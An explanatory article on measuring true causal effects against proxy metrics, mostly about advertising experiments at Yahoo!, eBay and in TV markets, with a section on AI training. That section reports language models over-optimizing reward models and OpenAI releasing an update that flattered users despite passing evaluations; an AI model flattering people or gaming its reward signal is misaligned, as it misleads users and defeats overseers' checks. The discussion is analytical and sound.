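# Checking the true effects of systems trained on proxy metrics, from online advertising to AI

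## What it means to measure a system's true effect

The true effect of a system is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. This definition applies to an advertisement, a new version of a chatbot or a driverless car. Advertisers call this effect incrementality, and statisticians call it a causal effect. Organizations rarely observe it in their normal operations. They have plenty of data on clicks, ratings, hours of use and sales that followed an ad, and many now run software that adjusts itself to increase these numbers.

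Proxy metrics can be weak evidence of a system's true effect, as research on advertising shows. *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2015) draws on twenty-five experiments at Yahoo! and on research at eBay. The Yahoo! experiments typically needed more than a million people to measure a campaign's return, and eBay's search ads often reached people who were likely to buy anyway. Developers also train and approve many AI systems on measures that stand in for the result they want. The overseer, who may be a developer, customer, auditor or regulator, then has to judge whether the system does what it should and how confident they can be about its true effect.

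### Two outcomes, one of them missing

*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) explains why a treatment's true effect is hard to measure. Each person has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and the effect on that person is the first minus the second. Nobody can observe both. If a child spends a year on a new arithmetic program and then takes a test, we can't observe the score the same child would have earned on the standard program. That unobserved outcome is the counterfactual, and Holland called the difficulty the fundamental problem of causal inference. When we flick a light switch to see what it does, we assume that nothing else in the room changes between one moment and the next, but customers and chatbot users change all the time.

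Statisticians get around the problem by estimating the average effect instead of the effect on each individual. In a randomized experiment, chance decides who gets the treatment. The treated people are then a fair sample of everyone, so their average outcome is a good estimate of what the average would have been if everyone had been treated. In the same way, the untreated people, called the control group, provide an estimate of the average if no one had been treated. Subtracting the second average from the first gives an estimate of the average true effect, because the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. Holland points out that this average may not match the effect on any particular person. A chatbot that helps most of its users a little and harms a few badly could have an average effect of zero.

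When something other than chance decides who gets the treatment, the comparison picks up an extra term. If the treatment does the same for everyone, Holland's algebra comes to this:

observed difference = true effect + difference between the groups had neither received the treatment

The last term is selection bias. A shop might show an ad only to people who browsed its site last week. Without the ad, they would have spent $26 each this month, and other customers would have spent $20. Even if the ad does nothing, the shop will see a $6 difference and may well credit the ad with it. Random assignment makes selection bias zero on average, but some remains by chance in any single experiment, and the rest of the statistics deals with how much.

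### Standard error, confidence interval and power

Suppose the same shop runs a proper experiment, showing the ad to a random 5,000 of 10,000 customers and withholding it from the other 5,000. Customers spend $20 a month on average, but most buy nothing and a few spend hundreds, so the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average, is $50. The standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance. For the difference in average spending between two groups of n people each, it is the standard deviation times the square root of 2/n, which here is $50 × 0.02, or $1.

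Suppose the customers who saw the ad spent $1.50 more than the others. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors, here $2, to either side of the estimate, so it runs from −$0.50 to $3.50. The data do not rule out any true effect in that range at the 95% level. If the shop keeps 50 cents of every dollar of sales and the ad costs 50 cents per person, it breaks even at an effect of $1. The interval therefore ranges from an ad that reduces sales, so that the shop loses more than it spent on the ad, to one that earns back three and a half times its cost.

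The 95% describes how the method performs over many uses. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that if researchers repeatedly compute such intervals in valid applications, 95% of the intervals will contain the true effect. It is not the probability that this particular interval contains the true effect. The 95% also depends on every other assumption being correct, including that the random assignment worked and that nobody chose which analysis to publish by looking at the results.

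Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. "Detects" usually means that the 95% interval excludes zero, which researchers call a statistically significant result. For the shop, that requires an estimate at least about $2 from zero. If the true effect is exactly $1, enough to break even, the estimate will be that far from zero only about one time in six. The shop would have paid for an experiment that was very likely to find no significant effect, whether or not the ad was worth buying.

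How many people would have been enough? Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, offered a rule that is easy to remember. By convention researchers aim for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level, "two-sided" meaning that the test looks for effects in either direction. The estimate must clear two standard errors. About 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard errors below its center, so the true effect has to be at least 2.84 standard errors. Putting in the formula for the standard error and solving for n gives, to a close approximation,

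n = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

where n is the number of people in each group. The shop needs 16 × 50², or 40,000 people per group, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $1. For an effect of 50 cents it needs 160,000, and for 25 cents 640,000. Each time the effect halves, the number of people quadruples, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of n.

Lehr's rule is approximate, but smaller effects generally require much larger samples. In *Designing Experiments to Measure Incrementality on Facebook*, Liu, Bettaney and Chamberlain (2018) calculated the audience sizes needed by advertisers with a 5% purchase rate. They measure the effect as lift, the true effect as a percentage of the outcome without the ad. Detecting a 10% lift takes about 54,000 people across the two groups, a 5% lift about 204,000, and a 1% lift nearly five million. These figures assume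 a one-sided test, which needs somewhat fewer people than the two-sided test assumed by Lehr's rule.

### "No effect found" and "large effect ruled out"

Suppose the shop's estimate had been 10 cents. With 5,000 people per group, the interval runs from −$1.90 to $2.10. With 500,000 per group, the standard error falls to 10 cents and the interval runs from −$0.10 to $0.30. Either way, the shop could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant effect. But it would learn almost nothing from the smaller experiment, since the ad might still be worth twice its cost, whereas the larger one would show that the ad falls well short of breaking even.

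Medical researchers have sometimes mistaken a failure to detect an effect for evidence that there was none. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers enrolled 100 patients, although their own calculation called for 1,800. If the difference they cared about was real, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result, which is about as often as such a test gives a false alarm when two treatments are identical. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. The paper also describes 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after heart attacks. Only five showed a significant effect, but an analysis of all 24 together found that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Doctors were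 slow to recognize the value of the main drug because so many of the trials had looked negative.

Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, reports that about half of scientific papers misread non-significant results as showing no effect. The remedy is to decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then check whether the interval excludes effects that large. Halsey illustrates this with invented data on the heart rates of red deer, where a difference of less than 10 beats a minute is too small to matter. If the whole interval lies between −10 and 10, a researcher can conclude that there is no meaningful difference. If the interval includes zero but extends below −10, the study is inconclusive and the researcher needs more data. An ordinary significance test doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

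An overseer's decision depends a good deal on who has to prove what. Altman and Bland think it is usually reasonable to refuse a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it. They are much less comfortable requiring positive evidence of harm before acting on a suspected hazard, because "no evidence of harm" may mean only that nobody has looked hard enough.

### Proxy metrics and training on a reward

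Because true effects are so hard to measure, organizations mostly rely on proxy metrics, which are easily measured quantities used in place of the result that matters. Lewis and colleagues describe the click-through rate, the share of ad showings that lead to a click, as a proxy for the purchases an advertiser wants. They also say it has been enormously useful for matching ads to people.

A proxy metric tends to become unreliable when an optimizer is trained on it. An optimizer is any system that adjusts its behavior to raise a score, such as an algorithm that learns whom to show an ad. Clicks may track sales reasonably well until the algorithm learns to show the ad to people who click on everything and buy nothing. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

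Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are optimizers during the stage of their training that uses a method called reinforcement learning. Lambert (2025) introduces the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with a thermostat that at first switches a heater on and off at random. It earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. Over many rounds, it shifts toward the choices that earned points, until it heats the room when it is cold without anyone having to write that rule.

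A language model first learns to continue text from a vast collection of documents, and to answer questions from examples. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its next stage of training. The model writes responses to a prompt, and reward signals supply a rating for each one. OpenAI then updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Over many repetitions, this moves the model toward whatever the ratings favor.

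Where the ratings come from matters a great deal. For a mathematics problem a program can check the answer. For advice or conversation no such check exists, so developers ask people to compare pairs of responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. Its predictions then serve as the score. Because the reward model is itself a proxy, developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the model they started with. In simplified form, training maximizes

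reward − β × distance from the starting model

where a larger β (beta) holds the model closer to its starting point. The penalty slows the exploitation of a faulty reward but cannot repair the fault. Lambert calls over-optimization of this kind "fundamental and unavoidable" and gives the example of models that learn to write long, confident responses which score well and help no more than before.

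In an experiment that Lambert reproduces, Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a language model against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. This check is sensible and easy to run, but it still compares one proxy with another. If the raters shared a weakness for flattery, both reward models would have learned to reward it.

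### Four ways a check can fail

An overseer's check of a system can fail because of noise, as the shop's did with 5,000 customers per group. The system has an effect, but the experiment is too small to detect it. This is the easiest of the failures to notice and fix, because a wide confidence interval shows the uncertainty and adding more people narrows the interval.

A confidence interval doesn't show whether a comparison is biased. If the treated people would have done better anyway, a larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong number. Lewis and colleagues consider this danger especially serious in advertising, where the true effect explains so little of the variation in purchases that a slight bias can be larger than the effect itself. They advise suspicion whenever someone claims that a method without random assignment is more precise than an experiment.

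A flawless experiment can also measure the wrong outcome. Random assignment makes it possible to measure a change's true effect on clicks, or on how many users press a thumbs-up button, without measuring its effect on sales or on the users themselves. OpenAI treats its pre-release evaluations as a proxy for how useful a model is. It has acknowledged releasing an update that did well on most of those evaluations and in trials with users but turned out to flatter people. More data would have helped only if some of it had measured flattery.

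Finally, the harm may be too rare to appear in a test. If an event has not occurred in n independent cases, the 95% interval for its rate runs from zero to about 3/n, because at a rate of 3/n there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no cases. This is the "rule of three" of Hanley and Lippman-Hand, which *Missing data as data* recommends for judging how much evidence an absence of reports provides. A developer that tests a chatbot on 3,000 people and sees no case of some grave harm can exclude rates above about one in 1,000, but that rate would still mean 100,000 people harmed among 100 million users. A harm that also happens without the system requires an even larger sample, because the overseer has to tell two small rates apart. By Lehr's rule, an experiment would need about 24,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a system had doubled a risk of one in 1,000.

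## Twenty-five display-ad experiments at Yahoo!

Between 2007 and 2011, Yahoo! and seven large advertisers ran randomized experiments on display ads, the banners and boxes beside a web page's content. The typical campaign reached more than a million people, and the researchers counted purchases and new accounts instead of clicks. Few companies test their advertising this well. Even so, most of the experiments were too small for the researchers to distinguish a very profitable campaign from one that only broke even.

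Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analyzed 25 display-ad experiments at Yahoo!, which covered $2.8 million of advertising. Nineteen of the experiments were for five retailers, and six were for two financial firms that wanted people to open accounts. The median campaign cost $75,000, and the median length was two weeks. Both economists did much of the work at Yahoo!, and they published it again in 2015, with the same main findings, as *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*.

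Lewis and colleagues describe one retailer's experiment in more detail. Yahoo! and the retailer matched nearly 1.6 million customers by name and address, then withheld the ads from a random 19% of them. Sales were nearly 5% higher in the group that could see the ads, enough to earn back almost twice what the ads cost. But 95% of customers bought nothing in a given week, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the ads had exactly broken even, an experiment like this would have had only a 21% chance of detecting any effect.

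A second analysis of the same data also used changes in each customer's purchases over time, so it relied partly on differences that did not come from random assignment. It estimated that 93% of the extra sales took place in shops and that 78% came from people who never clicked on an ad. *Over 80 percent of online ad effect is on offline sales* (2017), a news report on a later Yahoo! experiment with a national clothing retailer, reports similar results. A retailer that judged such ads by clicks or online orders would miss most of their effect on sales.

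### A typical campaign

To show where the difficulty comes from, Lewis and Rao constructed a representative campaign from the median figures of the retail experiments. It costs 14 cents per person, which pays for 20 to 100 showings of the ad. During the two-week campaign, customers spend an average of $7 each, with a standard deviation of $75. The retailer keeps half of each dollar of sales as gross profit.

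Suppose the retailer wants a 25% return on investment (ROI), the profit caused by the ads, minus their cost, as a percentage of the cost. It then needs 14 cents × 1.25, or 17.5 cents, of extra gross profit per person. At a 50% margin, that means 35 cents of extra sales. This would be a 5% lift, which is quite a good result for two weeks of banner ads. But the experiment has to find those 35 cents among purchases that vary by $75 from person to person:

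effect ÷ standard deviation = 0.35 ÷ 75 = 0.0047

Another way to express this is R², the share of all the variation in sales that the ads account for. If half the people see the ads, their average is 17.5 cents above the overall average and everyone else's is 17.5 cents below it. The ads therefore contribute 0.175² to a variance of 75², so

R² = ¼ × (0.35 ÷ 75)² = 0.0000054

or about five parts in a million. Selection bias that explained even one part in ten thousand would swamp the effect.

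An experiment detects the 35 cents if its t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, is large enough. With n people in each group, the expected t-statistic is the ratio above multiplied by the square root of n/2. For two million people split evenly, that is 0.0047 × 707, or 3.30. Lewis and Rao use a one-sided test for an increase and count any t-statistic above about 1.65 as significant, so an experiment of this size would detect the campaign about 95% of the time. With 200,000 people, the expected t-statistic is only 1.04, and the experiment would miss a campaign with a 25% return about three times in four.

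An experiment with two million people would still leave the retailer unsure whether to run the campaign again. The standard error would be about 11 cents of sales per person, or 38 percentage points of ROI. If the estimate equaled the true return of 25%, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 49% to a gain of about 99%. The retailer would know that the ads had increased sales, but not whether they had made money.

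### Telling a good return from breaking even

For most investments, the difference between a 10% return and no return matters a great deal. In the typical campaign, breaking even takes 28 cents of extra sales per person and a 10% return takes 30.8 cents, so the experiment has to detect a difference of 2.8 cents. Divided by $75, that is 0.00037. Lewis and Rao count an experiment as large enough if its expected t-statistic is 3, which gives it 91% power in a one-sided test. Solving for the size of each group gives

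n = 2 × (3 ÷ 0.00037)²

or about 130 million people. (Lehr's rule, with its slightly lower standard, gives about 115 million.) The two groups together would take in most of the population of the United States, and the ads for the treated half would cost about $18 million.

The table shows the same calculation for four questions an advertiser might ask about the typical campaign. The last column gives the number of actual experiments that met Lewis and Rao's standard.

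| Question | Returns to tell apart | Difference in sales per person | People needed per group | Experiments large enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the ads do anything? | −100% and 0% | $0.28 | 1.3 million | 10 of 25 |
| Were they a great success or only break-even? | 0% and 50% | $0.14 | 5.2 million | 3 of 25 |
| Did they earn a good return? | 0% and 10% | $0.028 | 130 million | none |
| Did they earn a modest return? | 0% and 5% | $0.014 | 520 million | none |

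Across the 25 experiments, the median standard error for ROI was 26 percentage points, so the median confidence interval was just over 100 points wide. An advertiser whose campaign appeared to break even could not rule out that it had lost half its money or returned 50%. The median retail experiment would have needed to be about sixty times larger to distinguish a 10% return from zero. For the financial firms, where nearly everyone opens no account and the few who do are worth about $1,000 each, it would have needed to be over 1,200 times larger.

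A 5% return in two weeks would also be extraordinary, since it is more than 100% a year. Lewis and Rao calculate that testing for a 5% annual return instead would require 676 times as much data, because the effect is 26 times smaller and the number of people needed grows with the square of that factor.

Better statistical methods help, but not nearly enough. The researchers had already used customers' past purchases, where they had them, to remove some of the noise. If past purchases explain half the variation in sales, the standard error falls by 29%, which is as good as doubling the number of people. Measuring sales for longer can make the result less precise, because the effect of an ad fades while the ordinary variation in shopping continues. An extra week helps only if its effect is more than about half the average of the weeks before. If an ad raises sales by 5% in the first week and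 2% in the second, the third week is worth including only if the effect is still above about 1.75%. For this reason, researchers usually stop after one to four weeks, and they miss any effect on sales after that.

### Why a cheap ad should have a small effect

A profitable ad can have a very small effect because it costs so little to show. If an ad costs half a cent to show and each sale brings $30 of profit, it breaks even by winning one extra customer in every 6,000 people who see it. If it won ten, the advertiser would get 5 cents of profit for each half cent spent, and both it and its competitors would want to show far more ads. Showing the ad again to the same people would have less effect each time, and competition for ad space would raise the price. Advertisers should stop buying more when one more showing earns roughly what it costs. Lewis and Rao argue that at this point, which economists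 call an equilibrium, any single campaign should have a small effect.

The argument is incomplete because it assumes that advertisers can tell which ads are profitable. If the typical campaign brought in ten times its cost, it would raise sales by $2.80 per person. An experiment with 200,000 people would easily detect that, so bargains of that size should not last long. But an ad that loses half its cost raises sales by only 14 cents less per person than a break-even ad, and the advertiser would need five million people in each group to tell the two apart reliably. Competition can therefore keep the effects of ads from being very large without ensuring that ads pay for themselves.

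Finding the best amount to spend is even harder. Each additional dollar usually brings in less than the one before, so a company should stop when the last dollar brings in just a dollar of profit. Past that point, additional spending loses money, though the campaign as a whole may still show a positive return. To find that point, the company has to compare two similar levels of spending, and the difference in sales between them is smaller than the difference between a campaign and no campaign.

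### Why similar firms spend such different amounts

Companies get such weak feedback on their advertising that they can hold very different beliefs about how well it works for years, so Lewis and Rao predicted that similar firms would spend very different amounts on it. Among online brokers with the same gross margins, they found that E\*Trade spent 12.6% of its revenue on advertising, Scottrade 8.5% and TD Ameritrade less than 2%. They report similar gaps in most of the industries they compared. The gap was smaller among mobile phone carriers, where T-Mobile spent about twice the share of revenue that AT&T did. Companies can also have good reasons to choose different strategies, and Lewis and Rao call the evidence "by no means conclusive."

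In Freakonomics' *Does Advertising Actually Work?*, a podcast episode on TV ads, the economist Steven Levitt describes visiting a large retailer that spent almost a billion dollars a year on advertising. The executives told him they didn't know whether it worked. Ad buyers may not be eager to find out. Lewis and Rao point out that if a buyer's bonus depends on the returns the boss believes the ads produce, the buyer gains by passing on good estimates and leaving out bad ones. With estimates this noisy, there will usually be some good ones to pass on, and the boss has little data to contradict them.

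Other fields probably share this problem. A World Bank blog post on the 2013 draft suggests that firms may be slow to adopt better management practices because they also can't tell whether a change has worked. Lewis and Rao compare advertising to vitamins. In a trial of vitamin E among nearly 40,000 healthy women, the confidence interval for heart attacks ran from a 23% reduction in risk to an 18% increase. At $1 million per heart attack, that interval was $192 million wide, while the pills cost $2.1 million. A cheap product needs only a tiny effect on a rare and expensive event to be worth buying, and a trial of tens of thousands of people may be far too small to detect that effect.

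### The winner's curse

Small experiments also lead a company to overestimate the effects of its ads if it pays attention only to the successes. Suppose again that the typical campaign truly raises sales by 35 cents per person, and that the retailer tests it on 200,000 people. The standard error is about 34 cents, so the result is significant only if the estimate exceeds about 55 cents. Every significant result will therefore overstate the true effect by more than half. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the significant ones will average about 76 cents, or 2.2 times the true effect. The retailer would think it had earned a return of about 170% when the true return was 25%.

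This is called the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the prize was worth. Statisticians also use the term "exaggeration factor". Lewis and colleagues warn of the problem in their discussion of the same campaign. It can happen without any cheating, because each experiment is unbiased by itself and the bias comes from discarding the ones that found nothing.

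A significant result from such a small test is also weak evidence that an ad is good. A worthless ad would pass the test 5% of the time, and when it did, its estimated effect would average about 69 cents, close to the 76 cents for the good campaign. With two million people, almost all the good campaign's results are significant, so few are discarded and the average exaggeration is only about 3%. A company that can't afford so large a test can repeat the experiment on its apparent winners and use only the new results, which will be noisy but not inflated by the selection.

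### Television ads for 288 brands

American companies spent $66 billion on television advertising in 2019. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) estimated the returns on such advertising for 288 established brands of packaged consumer goods. They combined weekly sales from 12,671 stores between 2010 and 2014 with records of how many households saw each brand's ads in each local television market.

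Nobody had randomized these ads, so the researchers looked for variation that was close to accidental. Advertisers buy as much as 80% of their airtime well in advance, and the leftover slots often come in bundles, so a city may see more of a brand's ads in one week than the next for reasons unrelated to local demand. The researchers adjusted for the store, the time of year, national trends and prices, then treated the remaining variation as random. That would be a mistake if advertisers could target brief local jumps in demand. As a check, the researchers compared counties on either side of the borders between television markets and found nearly identical overall results.

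The researchers measured the effect as an elasticity, the percentage by which present and future sales rise when advertising rises by 1%. For the median brand it was 0.014, so 10% more advertising would raise sales by 0.14%. Two-thirds of the estimates were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Those estimates may have been too imprecise to rule out large effects, as in many of the Yahoo! experiments. But the median fell to 0.0085 when the researchers kept only the brands for which they had at least an even chance of detecting an elasticity of 0.05, the average for established products in a set of randomized cable television experiments from the 1980s.

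Earlier reviews of published studies reported average elasticities above 0.15, roughly ten times the new median. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that publication bias is part of the reason. If journals prefer significant results and most studies are small, the winner's curse will inflate the average across published studies. A manager who relies on that average will expect too much from the next campaign.

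The researchers then estimated ROI, assuming that manufacturers keep 30% of the retail price as margin. The median brand lost 88% of what it spent on advertising in a given week, holding its advertising in other weeks fixed. The return was negative for more than 80% of brands. The results are less clear when a brand's whole advertising schedule is compared with no advertising. The median return was −57%, but about a third of brands had a positive return, and for 58% the confidence interval included both profits and losses. The study is therefore better evidence that most of these brands advertised too much than that they should have stopped advertising. AdExchanger's *How Often Does Advertising Really Pay Off*, a trade-press response, praises the quality of the research but suggests that advertising may have other benefits, such as letting a brand charge higher prices. The ROI calculation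 would miss any benefit from higher prices because it holds prices constant.

### Small firms, big campaigns and the difference between unknown and zero

Lewis and Rao say that their results don't necessarily apply to small firms, new products or television ads that ask viewers to order at once. For example, a new shop's customers might spend an average of 70 cents each, with a standard deviation of $7.50, instead of the $7 and $75 in the typical campaign. If the shop pays the same 14 cents per person for its ads, it still needs 35 cents of extra sales per person for a 25% return, but that is now a 50% lift. With 200,000 people, the expected t-statistic is 10.4 instead of 1.04, so the shop could learn in two weeks whether its ads were profitable, which a department store might never find out. Large advertisers account for most of the money spent, though, and some have even noisier sales than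 the retailers in the study. For carmakers, by a rough calculation, the standard deviation of monthly sales per person is about twenty times the average.

The campaigns were also fairly modest. Spending more per person makes the effect easier to detect, because a more expensive ad has to cause more sales to pay for itself. One retailer ran two campaigns that cost $180,000 each. The first spent 11 cents per person on 1.6 million people, and the standard error of its ROI was 57 percentage points. The second spent 39 cents per person on 460,000 people, and its standard error was 15 points. Some of the improvement came from less volatile sales during the second campaign, but Lewis and Rao attribute most of it to the heavier spending. However, a company that concentrates its budget this way measures the return on an unusually intense campaign, which may be more advertising than it would want to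 buy.

Lewis and Rao also considered a very large hypothetical campaign, in which a broadcaster shows a Super Bowl commercial to a random half of 100 million viewers at a cost of $1 million. By their estimate, a company needs annual revenue of at least $2.1 billion to afford the ad. At a 50% margin, it could reliably tell a 10% return from zero only if its revenue was below about $3.5 billion, because a larger company's sales would obscure the effect. To detect a 5% return, its revenue would have to be below $1.7 billion, which is too low to afford the ad.

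These results don't show that display ads are ineffective, since a confidence interval 100 points wide is consistent with large profits as well as large losses. The Next Web's *Here's what Freakonomics gets wrong about advertising* (2021) objects that many decision-makers now treat advertising as "guilty until proven innocent." That standard would reject nearly every individual campaign, because an experiment usually couldn't prove that even a very good one was profitable.

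Collections of experiments show more clearly whether display ads have any effect. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017), in *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover*, examined 432 experiments on Google's display network, with about four million users each on average. In the 184 that recorded conversions, meaning purchases or other actions the advertiser wanted, the median lift was 8%. Of these, 53 showed a statistically significant increase, compared with about five expected by chance if none of the ads had worked. The ads also raised visits to the advertisers' websites by a median of 17%. The extra visitors were less likely to buy than ordinary ones, so an advertiser that used visits as its proxy metric would typically have overestimated the effect on sales. Google did not share the details of the campaigns, and the researchers could not determine how many were worth their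 cost.

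## eBay's test of switching off its search ads

In 2012, eBay switched off its ads for ordinary product searches, such as "cell phone", in about 30% of the United States. Over the next 60 days, the sales that eBay credited to search ads fell by more than 72% in those areas, but its total sales hardly changed. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014), economists who worked at eBay's research lab, describe the test in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*. They estimated that eBay was losing 63 cents of every dollar it spent on these ads. The kind of calculation that many advertisers use had shown a profit of more than $14 per dollar when applied to eBay's data.

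### How attribution credits a sale

Few advertisers run experiments like this. Most rely on attribution, which credits sales to ads based on which ads buyers saw or clicked, without a control group. Suppose a woman clicks on an ad for shoes on Monday and buys nothing. Over the next few days she sees more ads for the same shoes, because advertisers often target people who have already shown interest, a practice called retargeting. On Thursday she clicks on one and buys the shoes. Last-click attribution gives all the credit to Thursday's ad. Lewis and colleagues describe another rule that gives 40% of the credit to the first ad, 40% to the last and the remaining 20% to those in between.

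She may have made up her mind on Wednesday and used the ad as a convenient way to reach the shop. That would undermine the argument for the last-click rule, which is that the sale would not have happened without that click. Both rules divide all the credit among the ads, even though she might have bought the shoes without seeing any of them. Attribution can also give ads too little credit. A rule that requires a click gives none to ads that people see but don't click on, which accounted for most of the extra sales in the Yahoo! retailer's experiment.

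The main danger in measuring the effect of search ads is crediting them with sales that would have happened anyway. A search engine shows an ad to people who have just typed in what they are looking for, and many of them are about to buy it. eBay credited its ads with everything a customer bought within 24 hours of clicking on one of its paid links on Google.

### Ads on eBay's own name

The economists began with brand keywords, which are search terms that include the company's name, such as "ebay shoes". Someone who types this probably already plans to visit eBay. The results page shows a paid link to the site and, usually just below it, a free one. eBay pays the search engine only if the person clicks the paid link.

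In March 2012, eBay stopped buying these ads on Yahoo! and Microsoft's MSN but kept buying them on Google. Clicks to eBay from MSN then fell by 5.6%. Some of that drop was seasonal, and when the economists used traffic from Google to adjust for this, the loss shrank to 0.5%. Nearly everyone who would have clicked on an ad clicked on a free link instead.

When eBay switched off its search ads on MSN, it kept 99.5% of all its clicks from there and lost about 1.5% of the clicks it had been paying for. Blake and colleagues report the 99.5% as the share of lost clicks that came back through free links, but it is a share of all clicks. The estimated loss has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so the true loss could have been as high as 4% of all clicks, or roughly an eighth of the paid ones. Even then, eBay would have been paying mostly for visitors it could have had for free.

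A second test, on Google that July, had no comparison group, and traffic from Google fell by 3%. In January 2013, eBay switched off its brand ads in eight of Germany's 16 states, chosen at random, and measured sales instead of clicks. The economists found no effect, but with so few states, the confidence interval included the possibility that the ads raised sales by about 2%, which could easily have paid for them. The evidence against brand ads therefore comes mainly from the click data.

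### Ads for everything else

eBay also bid on more than 100 million other keywords and combinations of keywords. Here the ads had a better chance of bringing in new business, because a person who searches for "used gibson les paul" may not know that eBay sells guitars, and eBay may not appear among the free links.

Google let advertisers choose where their ads appeared, using 210 areas that roughly match the country's local television markets. The *Supplement to "Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness"* (2015) explains how eBay chose where to switch off its ads. The economists picked 133 areas at random and divided them into groups of 68 and 65 with similar past sales. A coin toss decided that the group of 68 would lose its ads. The economists then compared the change in sales in those areas with the change everywhere else, a method called difference-in-differences.

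They estimated that the ads raised sales by 0.66%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4% to 1.7%. To turn this into a return on investment, they used public figures, because eBay's own were confidential. eBay's annual US revenue was about $2.88 billion, and it spent about $51 million a year on Google ads. An increase of 0.66% is worth about $19 million of revenue, or 37 cents for each dollar spent, so

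ROI = 19 ÷ 51 − 1 = −63%

The economists compared this with what eBay would have concluded from ordinary records of spending and revenue before the test.

| Method | Estimated ROI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Regression of revenue on ad spending | 4,173% | 4,139% to 4,205% |
| The same, with controls for area and date | 1,632% | 697% to 2,265% |
| Experiment | −63% | −124% to −3% |

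Blake and colleagues summarize the first two figures as more than 4,100% and more than 1,400%. The plain regression has by far the narrowest interval and is the furthest from the experimental result. In that regression, areas and days with 10% more ad spending had about 9% more revenue. But eBay paid for each click, so busy days and large cities would have brought both more ad spending and more sales even if the ads had persuaded nobody. Controlling for area and date removes the effects of lasting differences between cities and of nationwide busy days, but not the effect of a burst of interest in one city on one day.

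The interval around the −63% estimate includes −100%, so the ads may have had no effect. It narrowly excludes a profit, because the ads needed to raise revenue by about 1.8% to pay for themselves and the interval's upper end corresponds to a 1.7% increase. The interval also treats the public spending figure as exact. If eBay spent 5% less than that, the interval would include breaking even.

A second calculation is more reassuring because the economists made it in dollars, using eBay's own records of spending and revenue in each area. It put the return at −80%, with an interval from about −112% to −48%. Another analysis, which used only the fully random choice of the 133 areas, found an even smaller effect on sales, 0.2%, but its standard error of 1.1 percentage points was too large to show whether the ads were profitable. Together, the results make it likely that eBay was losing money on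 these ads in the short run, and they rule out a return of 1,400%.

### Clicks that the ads caused and sales that they didn't

When eBay switched off its non-brand ads, its total clicks fell by 2%, a loss equal to about 58% of the paid clicks that had disappeared. Researchers at Google had reported something similar from their own experiments, in which 89% of paid clicks would not have happened without the ads. An advertiser that ran a proper experiment but measured only clicks would have judged the ads effective.

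The extra clicks brought in very little money, partly because people go back and forth between Google and eBay several times while shopping, so one customer can produce many clicks. With fewer ads to click on, customers made fewer of these trips. Many other customers reached eBay another way. When visits through paid links fell by 1%, visits through free search links rose by 0.5% and direct visits to the site rose by 0.23%.

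### Who responded to the ads

Some people did buy more because of the ads. The ads increased the number of new users and raised sales to people who had bought only once or twice in the year before the test, but they had almost no effect on customers who had bought three or more times. They also made no difference to people who had bought within the past two months, but had a clear effect on those who had not bought anything for more than a year.

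This fits the explanation that search ads work by telling people something they don't know, since regular customers already know that eBay sells guitars. The economists also compared 378 product categories and found no consistent pattern. Fewer than 5% showed a significant effect, about as many as chance would produce.

Most of the ad money went on regular customers. They click often because they visit often. Even people who bought more than 50 times a year made 4% of their purchases after clicking on a paid link. Attribution made the ads look most successful with these customers. eBay could perhaps have made a profit by advertising only to people who rarely or never used the site. A new customer may also keep buying for years, and a 60-day test doesn't count those later purchases. Blake and colleagues did not estimate how much such a customer would have to be worth to justify the spending.

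### How little selection it takes

The experiment and the regressions differ because of selection bias. Lewis and Rao show why this bias can be so large in advertising. Their half-cent ad breaks even if it wins one extra customer, worth $30 of profit, in every 6,000 people. They calculate that if the people who see the ad were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than those who don't, which they call a very modest degree of targeting, the selection bias would be 600 times the true effect.

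That figure is right only if "10%" means ten percentage points, for example a rise from 5% to 15%, which is not modest:

0.10 ÷ (1 ÷ 6,000) = 600

If 5% of people would normally buy and the targeted group is 10% more likely to do so, 5.5% of that group would buy. The difference of half a percentage point makes the bias 0.005 × 6,000 = 30 times the true effect.

Suppose 300 of 6,000 ordinary people would buy a product, while of 6,000 targeted people, 330 would buy it without the ad and 331 with it. Someone who compares the two groups will credit the ad with 31 sales, when it caused only one. Those 31 sales are worth $930 in profit and the ad cost $30, so it appears to return 3,000% when it only broke even. A useless ad would appear to break even if the people who saw it had a 5.017% chance of buying instead of 5%. No advertiser could be confident of matching two groups of customers that closely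 without random assignment.

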